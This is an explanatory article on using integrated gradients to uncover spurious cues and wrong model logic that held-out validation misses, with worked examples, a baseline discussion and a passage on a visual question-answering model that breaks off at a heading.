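# Using integrated gradients to find wrong model logic that validation data miss

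## Why a model can pass validation with the wrong logic

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It gives each feature of an input, such as a word in a question or a pixel in an image, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output, and the set of scores is called an attribution. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published the method in 2017. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied it to three question-answering models that scored at or near the best at the time, and found that all three ignored important parts of the questions. The usual check on a model, its accuracy on examples it did not train on, can miss such faults entirely.

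### Held-out data and coverage gaps

A developer usually starts with one collection of labelled examples and divides it into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training set. The developer then uses the validation set to choose settings and pick the best of several candidate models, and keeps the test set for a final estimate of accuracy on new data. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the validation and test sets, which are both held-out data.

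Most developers split their data into training and validation sets at random. This keeps the sets alike, so a drop in accuracy from training to validation points to memorising rather than to a chance difference between the sets. But sets that are alike also lack the same kinds of input. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of cows, which stand on grass in most photographs. If the data include no picture of a cow on a beach, the validation set won't have one either. Cows on beaches are then a coverage gap, a kind of input that occurs in use but is absent or rare in the held-out data. Adding more photographs from the same source will not close this gap, and the paper notes that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) similarly notes that held-out language data often contain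 the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them may overestimate real-world performance.

What a held-out test does guarantee is fairly narrow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as a statement about expected loss,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is, and $P$ is the distribution that produced the training data. A good held-out score is evidence that this average is low for future data from $P$. It is an average, so a rare kind of input hardly moves it: if one held-out example in a thousand is of that kind, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. If the kind is absent, the model loses nothing.

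Developers can sometimes measure a coverage gap directly. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus et al., 2022) describes each image by four discrete factors and lists the pairs of factor values that occur in the training data. An image with even one pair missing from that list counts as uncovered. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, its accuracy was 0.49 on covered images and 0.18 on uncovered ones. The result depends heavily on the choice of factors. The relation between coverage and error disappeared when they left out one factor, which they had derived from a second network that compresses the images. For photographs or free-text questions, nobody can list all the factors that might matter.

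### Spurious cues and wrong logic

A coverage gap does harm when a model has learned something that works only outside the gap. Grass goes with cows in the data, so a model can score well by detecting grass. Grass is here a spurious cue: a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but has no proper bearing on it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version of the idea. Split the input into a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$, and let $y$ be the right answer. During training the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part carries, and in deployment it adds none:

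$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid c,s)\neq P_{\text{train}}(y\mid c),\qquad P_{\text{deploy}}(y\mid c,s)=P_{\text{deploy}}(y\mid c).$$

A model has wrong logic if it relies on spurious cues or neglects features that should matter, even on inputs it answers correctly. For example, a question-answering model that ignores the noun in most questions has wrong logic, though it may not rely on any single spurious cue.

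The breast-imaging dataset *SpurBreast* illustrates how far validation accuracy can mislead. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) took magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of breast-cancer patients at one university hospital and trained models to decide whether a single slice of a scan contains a tumour. Some scans came from machines with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and others from 3-tesla machines, a difference nobody can see in the images. The researchers set aside 150 patients at random as a test set, then sorted the rest so that, in both the training and validation sets, slices with tumours came from the weaker machines and slices without tumours came from the stronger ones. The test set did not have this correlation.

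They repeated the exercise with other features and also trained models on data without a planted correlation. The table gives accuracy for two common image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The row without a cue is from the version with 400 training patients, the same number as for field strength.

| Feature tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B, validation | ViT-B, test |
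|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Surgery type | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Image flipped vertically | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

With field strength as the cue, both networks were almost perfect on validation data and close to chance on the test data. They had learned to call 1.5-tesla images positive and 3-tesla images negative. Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and flipping experiments ten more times with different patients and got the same pattern each time. The validation score was misleading in this case, because a developer using it to choose between the ResNet-50s in the first and fifth rows would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about tumours.

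Two things limit what we can conclude from the experiment. First, the planted cues matched the label perfectly, which will seldom happen by accident, and the weaker rows of the table are probably closer to ordinary practice. When surgery type was tied to the label, test accuracy was only three or four points lower than in the row without a cue, so models do not rely equally on every cue in the data. Second, Won and colleagues deliberately kept the correlation out of their test set. If they had pooled the skewed data and drawn the test patients from the same pool, test accuracy would presumably also have been 0.99, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

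Many public benchmarks are in roughly this position. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from the training questions of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small language model on the text alone. Without ever processing an X-ray, this model outscored the leading image-reading models of the time on the held-out test questions and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Whichever wording patterns the model was using were also present in the held-out questions.

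In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in large general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task. They picked 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed cannot be answered without the accompanying image. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 66.3 per cent of them correctly with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Reordering the answer options cut the score without images to 32.0 per cent. The questions therefore partly give away their answers. The gain of nearly 29 points with the image suggests that the model uses the image substantially, but the scores don't show how much it still relies on clues in the text when it has both. Finding that out requires examining the model on the complete input.

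### Shortcut learning and underspecification

A common name for passing validation with the wrong logic is shortcut learning, which comes from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network can therefore solve the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on a held-out set with the same layout, so accuracy on that set can't distinguish them. A simple fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in different positions.

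D'Amour and colleagues report that chance can determine which rule a model learns. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out accuracy. In one experiment, they trained the same image network 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the 50 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten retinal-disease models that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning also varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test.

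If using a spurious cue helps a model fit the data, as in SpurBreast, any model that fits the data well can be expected to use it. If a model can fit the data equally well with or without the cue, one training run may produce a model that relies on it and the next may not. D'Amour and colleagues argue that both happen. A developer therefore cannot determine what a given model has learned by studying the dataset alone, and a finding about one trained model may not hold after retraining.

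### From an attribution to a predicted failure

An attribution shows which parts of an input produced a particular trained model's answer. The input can be one the model answers correctly, so there is no need to find one on which it fails. IG compares the input with an uninformative baseline, such as an empty question, and adds up the model's gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. A high positive score means the feature pushed the output towards the answer, a negative score means it pushed the output away from the answer, and a score near zero means it had little effect.

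Mudrakarta and colleagues base their use of these scores on the premise that most people can look at a single question and say which words matter and what they are for. Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of questions and confirm that they represent what users will ask. Attributions replace that check with many small ones that people can often do. The premise suits question answering, where nearly everyone is competent, better than it suits radiology. A reader who cannot tell a 1.5-tesla scan from a 3-tesla one may look at the highlighted pixels and see nothing wrong.

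Granting the premise, the argument from an attribution to a fault in the model runs like this:

1. The attribution gives a feature a high score, and one infers that the model relies on that feature.
2. A person who knows the task judges that the answer ought not to depend on it.
3. One predicts that the model will fail on inputs where the feature and the right answer come apart.

A model can also neglect a feature that should matter. The feature then gets a low attribution score, and we can predict that the model will fail on inputs where changing the feature should change the answer.

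D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If an attribution for such a network gave the ink the highest scores, a dermatologist would immediately see that ink is not a symptom, and could predict that the network would miss unmarked cancers and perhaps flag harmless moles that had been marked. Ordinary validation data would contain few such cases, because the same doctors marked the lesions in every set.

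A feature's attribution score can be misleading about whether the model relies on that feature, because the attribution may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what the model does. People use their knowledge of the task to judge whether the model should rely on the feature, and that knowledge can also be mistaken. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human judgement, so a feature that seems odd to an expert is sometimes a discovery.

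Of the claims drawn from an attribution, the prediction that the model will fail most needs outside evidence. The scores describe the model's output on an existing input. They do not establish what the model would do without the cue, and it might well fall back on a proper feature that already supported the same answer. They also don't show how often inputs without the cue occur in use. To find out, someone has to edit existing inputs or collect new ones, and run the model on them. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this by altering questions, and they also used the results to check the attributions.

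Recent work on text classifiers gives some idea of how often a model uses the spurious cues it is suspected of using. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such cues in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts the other. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI (odds ratio 2.86), but they point out that this alone does not show that a model trained on the data uses the word. They therefore removed suspected cues from the sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the prediction changed. For the language model BERT, they confirmed nine of ten cues. For RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, they confirmed six, and in a separate sentiment task none. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used. The suspected cues came from statistics of the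 data, not from attributions, so these rates may not carry over to IG.

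## Computing integrated gradients for a prediction

Calculating integrated gradients requires a trained model, an input, a baseline and software that computes gradients, which every common deep-learning library includes. It requires no labels and no change to the model. Each calculation explains one number, such as the probability that a question-answering model assigns to the answer "very".

### The formula

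Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the model's output as a function of its input, $x$ is the input to explain and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph that start dark and grow brighter. The partial derivative is the gradient for feature $i$, the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. The integral averages this rate over the line. Multiplying by $x_i-x'_i$ turns the average rate into an amount of change in the output, just as multiplying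 an average speed by a duration gives a distance.

A simpler method would multiply the feature's value by the gradient at the input alone. That works for a linear model, whose gradients are just its coefficients, but it fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a single feature and the function

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the simpler method gives the feature no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1. Potts (2022) ran both methods on this function in a notebook for a Stanford course and got the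 same values.

The outputs of large networks flatten in a similar way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, tracked an image classifier's output for the correct class along the line from a baseline to a photograph. The output rose early and then hardly changed, so the gradient at the input may be least informative when the model is confident.

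The scores also add up. By the chain rule, the gradients times the differences sum to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\,d\alpha=F(x)-F(x').$$

This property, called completeness, puts the scores in the same units as the model's output. If the output is a probability, a score of 0.3 accounts for 30 percentage points of the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the input.

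### From the formula to a score per word

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for an ordinary network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain.
2. Choose a baseline and run the model on it.
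3. Construct $m$ inputs at equal steps along the line from the baseline to the input.
4. Compute the gradients at each of them, and average these for each feature.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.
6. For text, add up the scores that belong to each word.
7. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $F(x)-F(x')$. If the two are far apart, increase $m$ and repeat.

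Part of choosing an output is choosing which class to explain, usually the class the model predicted, right or wrong. Potts did this for a simple sentiment classifier that takes only word counts as input. The classifier had labelled a neutral sentence from a film review as positive: "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best." The word "best" had the highest attribution score, 0.43, followed by a comma at 0.045.

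The other part is whether to explain a probability or a logit, the raw score a classifier computes for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the probability for their question-answering models. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The two can give different attributions because probabilities have to sum to 1, so a word can raise the probability of one answer just by lowering the logits of the others.

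A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as an embedding, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. IG produces a score for every number in the list, but these scores mean little individually. Adding them up, signs included, gives one score per word or piece and leaves the total unchanged, so completeness still holds.

Some researchers process the scores further. *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, a 2026 study of models that handle both images and text, first *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) sums the scores in this way and then converts them to absolute values, reporting each word's share of the total. That makes inputs easier to compare but hides the direction of each effect. A toy function in Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, part of the documentation for a software package, illustrates the loss:

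$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At the input $(3,1)$ the output is 1, and with a baseline of zeros the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. Converting them to absolute shares gives 75 and 25 per cent, which hides that the second feature lowered the output.

### The axioms and their limits

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by its mathematical properties because they found experiments hard to interpret. Suppose someone deletes the highest-scoring pixels and the output drops. The attribution may be right, or the damaged image may simply be unlike anything in the training data. They therefore set out axioms that an attribution method should satisfy:

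- **Sensitivity(a):** if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Sensitivity(b):** if the output never depends on a feature, that feature gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
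- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry-preserving:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity(a), as the flat function shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the network, violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this by building the toy function above as two different networks. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each score the two differently. A developer using either method could therefore conclude that the networks behave differently when only their internal structure differs.

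Path methods integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input. The 2017 paper also claims that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about dividing a project's cost, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost. Neural networks can violate this assumption because raising an input can lower the output. The 2022 paper restored the result, for averages over suitable paths, by adding an axiom that rules out negative scores when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave several sets of axioms that only IG satisfies.

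These results support IG mathematically, but they don't determine what "contribution" should mean. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, whose smaller value limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

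The axioms also allow an influential feature to get a score of zero. Mudrakarta and colleagues write, in an informal summary, that influential variables always get some attribution, but this is only guaranteed when the input differs from the baseline in that one feature. A counterexample is the function $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,2)$, with a baseline of zeros. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1-x_2$, which equals $1-2\alpha$ along the line. It is positive on the first half and negative on the second, and averages zero, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 2.

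*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function to show how positive and negative effects on different routes through a network can cancel, and proposes scoring each route separately. Because effects can cancel, a near-zero IG score does not prove that the model neglects a word, but it is a reason to change the word and rerun the model.

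### Choosing a baseline

The scores are relative to the baseline, so a different baseline can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero, so that the scores divide up nearly all of the output, and that contains no signal of its own. An image of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the model's score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the first condition but not the second, so it would be a poor baseline for explaining an "elephant" prediction.

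For questions about images, Mudrakarta and colleagues use an empty question as the baseline, filled with padding, the placeholder that models use to bring texts to equal length. They keep the image rather than black it out because they want to measure the influence of the words given that image. The scores therefore divide up only the difference between the model's output with the question and its output from the image alone. When the model's top answer is the same with an empty question, they leave the example out because the attributions are uninformative. However, a model that gives the same answer without the question may be ignoring it entirely, so a developer should count these cases separately.

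For images, the usual baseline is black. If a feature equals its baseline value, then $x_i-x'_i=0$ and its score is zero, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, the black feathers of a blackbird therefore get no credit for identifying it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same problem in a dataset of skin photographs. Black is a strong sign of melanoma in that dataset, but a black baseline gives the dark lesion almost no importance. Someone checking the model could wrongly conclude that it ignores lesions, or could miss its reliance on black ink or the black markings of a ruler.

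Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example without images. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it would get a score of zero. They also compare other baselines for images:

- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail, but the scores then favour fine textures and edges over areas of even colour.
- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and hide the corresponding features.
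- The image farthest from the photograph in pixel values avoids such matches, but it contains a good deal of information about the original.

For molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues set the numbers describing every atom and every pair of atoms to zero. This input serves as a state with no chemical information, although no such molecule could exist.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for text: an embedding of zeros, the embedding of a padding token, the embedding of a mask token, and the mean of all embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors. A mask token has a clearer meaning for models that learn by filling in masked words because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, they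 have learned to treat the mask as missing information. Models that learn by predicting the next word, including most chatbots, have no equivalent token, and their training doesn't teach them to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

This may be a serious problem for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied a variant of IG, with a baseline of zeros, to one such model and found that the scores were concentrated on the earliest words, whatever their content. It concludes that IG performs poorly when the path leaves the kinds of input the model was trained on. The test used only 20 points and measured the size of each word's scores without their signs, so it doesn't show that other versions of IG would fail too. Still, results from the smaller question-answering models of 2018 may not carry over.

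A developer can also use a separate baseline for each word, replacing that word with a mask and keeping the rest of the sentence. Only that word then differs between the baseline and the input, so by completeness its score equals the model's output for the original sentence minus the output for the masked one. The developer can compute this difference by running the model twice, without gradients.

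### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as the average of IG over baselines from the data distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

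To estimate it, the software draws a random training example as $x'$ and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, computes the expression in brackets, and averages over many draws. The scores now sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel can get a non-zero score because most training images will have another colour there.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks built from synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, though mostly by narrow margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it needs more samples to produce stable scores. It can also understate spurious cues that are common in the training data. If most training images contain a ruler, most of the baselines will too, and the ruler's score will shrink even if the model relies on it heavily.

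Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the output fell. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did well on this test. When they instead deleted a box around the centre of the high-scoring region, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. *FRInGe* (2026) also describes the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem, because different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. It makes sense to try at least two baselines and to be wary of a suspected cue that appears with only one.

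### A worked example: the lesion and the ruler

Suppose we train a model to detect skin cancer in photographs, and doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the photograph shows a cancerous lesion and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ be 1 if it shows a ruler and 0 if not. The training and validation data contain only photographs with neither, $(0,0)$, labeled 0, and photographs with both, $(1,1)$, labeled 1. Photographs with only a ruler or only a cancerous lesion are a coverage gap.

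At least five simple models fit these data perfectly. The table shows their attributions at $(1,1)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$, and their outputs on the two inputs that the data don't cover.

| Model | Formula | IG at (1,1) | Output for a ruler alone, (0,1) | Output for a lesion alone, (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-only | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Ruler-only | $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
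| Both | $x_1x_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Either | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

In the "both" model, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ both features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages one half. Multiplying this average by the change in $x_1$, $1-0$, gives a score of 0.5, and $x_2$ gets the same score by the same argument. In the "either" model, the gradient for $x_1$ is $1-x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages one half. In the "average" model, the gradient is one half everywhere.

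All five models have 100 per cent validation accuracy. IG identifies the ruler-only model from just one photograph that the model classifies correctly. It also distinguishes the lesion-only model, whose logic is right, from the other four.

The "average", "both" and "either" models all have attributions of $(0.5,0.5)$. The ruler's score is a correct warning in each case, since a ruler is no evidence of cancer, but the models fail differently. The "either" model diagnoses cancer whenever it detects a ruler. The "both" model never diagnoses cancer from a ruler alone, but it misses every cancer photographed without one. The "average" model is undecided when there is a ruler without cancer or cancer without a ruler. A developer who inferred from the attributions that rulers cause false alarms would therefore be wrong about the "both" model.

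Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves each of the three functions unchanged, so the features must get equal scores, and completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. Any other symmetric model that fits the data will also get $(0.5,0.5)$, provided that IG exists for it. IG does not exist for $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which agrees with the "either" model on all four kinds of photograph, because, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, it has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Software may still return scores for this function, but they will depend on how the software handles ties.

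Averaging over baselines still gives the three models the same scores. If expected gradients draws its baselines equally from the two kinds of photograph in the data, half of them are identical to the input and contribute nothing. This halves every score, so each model gets $(0.25,0.25)$.

The models' outputs do differ along the line. At the midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, they are 0.5 for "average", 0.25 for "both" and 0.75 for "either", and a developer could record them while computing IG. But these outputs will not distinguish every pair of models. The function $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ has the same output as the "both" model at every point on the line, yet its output for a ruler alone is 0.5 instead of 0.

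Running the three models on $(0,1)$, a photograph of a ruler on healthy skin, tells them apart directly. Another way is to compute IG with a different baseline, $(1,0)$, a lesion without a ruler. The ruler's score at $(1,1)$ is then 0.5 for "average", 1 for "both" and 0 for "either". By completeness this score equals $1-F(1,0)$, so the new baseline helps by bringing in the model's output on an input the validation data don't cover. Mathematicians have proved much more general limits on what attributions can determine, but here one more query is enough to distinguish the models.

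### Checking the sum

The "both" model also shows how the approximation can go wrong. With four steps, the formula used by Sundararajan and colleagues takes gradients at the right-hand end of each step, where $\alpha$ is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each feature's score is

$$\frac{0.25+0.5+0.75+1}{4}=0.625 .$$

The scores sum to 1.25, but completeness requires 1. For the "either" model, the same four points give 0.375 per feature, a sum of 0.75. A developer who skipped the check might conclude that "both" relies more heavily on its features than "either" does, when the difference comes entirely from where the points are placed. More steps reduce the error, and with 20 the sum for "both" is 1.05, which just meets the 5 per cent tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest.

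Placing the points at the midpoints of the four steps also helps. There, $\alpha$ is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the average is exactly 0.5 per feature because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses both the points and their weights, is exact with $m$ points for any polynomial gradient up to degree $2m-1$. Feng and colleagues designed a network made only of polynomial operations, for which eight points are enough, but ordinary networks have no such guarantee. By default, Captum uses the Gauss–Legendre rule with 50 points and a baseline of zeros.

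Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Other researchers have needed more. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the relative error in the sum for an image classifier on roughly 40,000 photographs. It was 71 per cent with 16 steps, 37 per cent with 32, 17 per cent with 64 and 7 per cent with 128. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports trying between 300 and 30,000 steps for each image until the sum was precise enough. Every step requires another gradient calculation, which takes a lot of time and memory on large models.

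A gap that persists as the number of steps grows suggests a mistake in the code. The short teaching version of IG in Potts's notebook, for example, places the points correctly only if the baseline is zero. On the flat function from earlier, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0.5, its score approaches 0.25 as the number of steps grows, but completeness requires 0.5.

Individual scores can be inaccurate even when their sum is exactly right. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap in the sum equals the total numerical error along the path, but Swain and Singhi warn that errors for separate features can cancel. The function $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+2x_2-x_2^2$ is an example. At $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the exact scores are 1 and 1. Four steps with right-hand endpoints give 1.25 and 0.75, which sum to 2, as completeness requires. Doubling the number of steps would reveal the problem, because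 the scores would change to 1.125 and 0.875 while their sum stayed at 2.

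## Visual question answering: a model that ignores most of the question

The first model that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined answers questions about photographs. Vahid Kazemi and Ali Elqursh published it in 2017, and Mudrakarta's team chose it because it was easy to reproduce. It scored 61.1 per cent on the validation questions of VQA 1.0, a dataset of 614,163 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 204,721 photographs. The best model at the time scored 66.7 per cent.

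The model is a classifier that outputs a probability for each of the 3,000 most common answers in the training data. One part of the network processes the question word by word, and another uses the result to weight different regions of the image. Mudrakarta and colleagues changed only the questions and did not retrain the model.

### One question about bricks

One validation question is "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answers "very". The researchers computed IG for the probability of "very", using the same photograph with an empty question as the baseline. Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. "Symmetrical" did not, although the answer should depend on it most.

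They then changed the words with low scores, and the model still answered "very" when "symmetrical" became "spherical" and when the question became "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". In slides for a talk on the paper, Mudrakarta and colleagues add "big" and "asymmetrical", with the same result. Bricks can't be both very symmetrical and very asymmetrical, so the model must be ignoring the adjective. Some of the other variants are weak evidence, because "very" might be a fair answer to how big the bricks are, and a question about speaking bricks has no right answer. Only the original question comes from the validation data, and the model's answer to it is scored as fully correct.

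### From single questions to a ranking of words

One odd example proves little about a dataset of this size. To find out how general the neglect was, Mudrakarta and colleagues pooled the attributions and ran what they call an overstability test. Overstability is a model's tendency to keep its answer when the input changes in a way that should alter it. The procedure was:

1. Compute the attributions for the model's top answer to each question.
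2. Note which words have the highest scores.
3. Count how often each word comes top, and rank the words by that count.
4. Delete every word from the validation questions except the first $k$ in the ranking, and measure the model's accuracy.
5. Repeat for different values of $k$, from 0 up to the full vocabulary of 5,305 words.

If only "how" and "many" remain in the vocabulary, for instance, "How many players scored more than 10 goals?" becomes "How many".

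The first six words in the ranking were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". With "color" alone, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. With no words, it kept 44.3 per cent of it, an accuracy of about 27 per cent.

The one-word result is less striking than it sounds, because most of the retained accuracy was there before the researchers restored any words. Questions that don't contain "color" are still empty in that run, so the whole gain over empty questions came from the ones that do. The rest of the vocabulary also matters, since accuracy rose almost steadily as the researchers restored more words. But one-word questions are unlike anything in the training data, which would normally make a model do worse, so this model may need even less of a question than the test suggests.

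Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the model's answers to empty questions that it relies largely on the image. They may be right, but a model that answered "yes" to every empty question would also be correct some of the time, regardless of the image. Separating the two explanations would require removing the image as well.

They also suggest that the model uses generic words to work out the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then picks an answer of that type that suits the image. People use "how many" in the same way, so the fault is that nouns and adjectives often score so low, not that generic words score high. The ranking alone can't establish this, because it counts how often a word comes top, so a rare noun will rank low even if it decides the answer to every question it appears in.

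### The questions that IG had to leave out

The attributions do not cover questions for which the model gave the same top answer when the question was empty. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6 with an empty question and 0.7 with the full one, the attributions account for the difference of 0.1, but they don't explain why the model answered "yes" to the empty question.

These omitted questions are the most overstable cases, since the model gives the same answer without any of the words. There are probably many of them, because the model scores about 27 per cent without any question, and every example it gets right both with and without the question is dropped. The word ranking therefore comes from the questions where wording had the most effect. A developer who looked only at attributions would miss the worst of the problem, but could find it without computing a gradient by rerunning the model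 with empty questions.

### Replacing the noun

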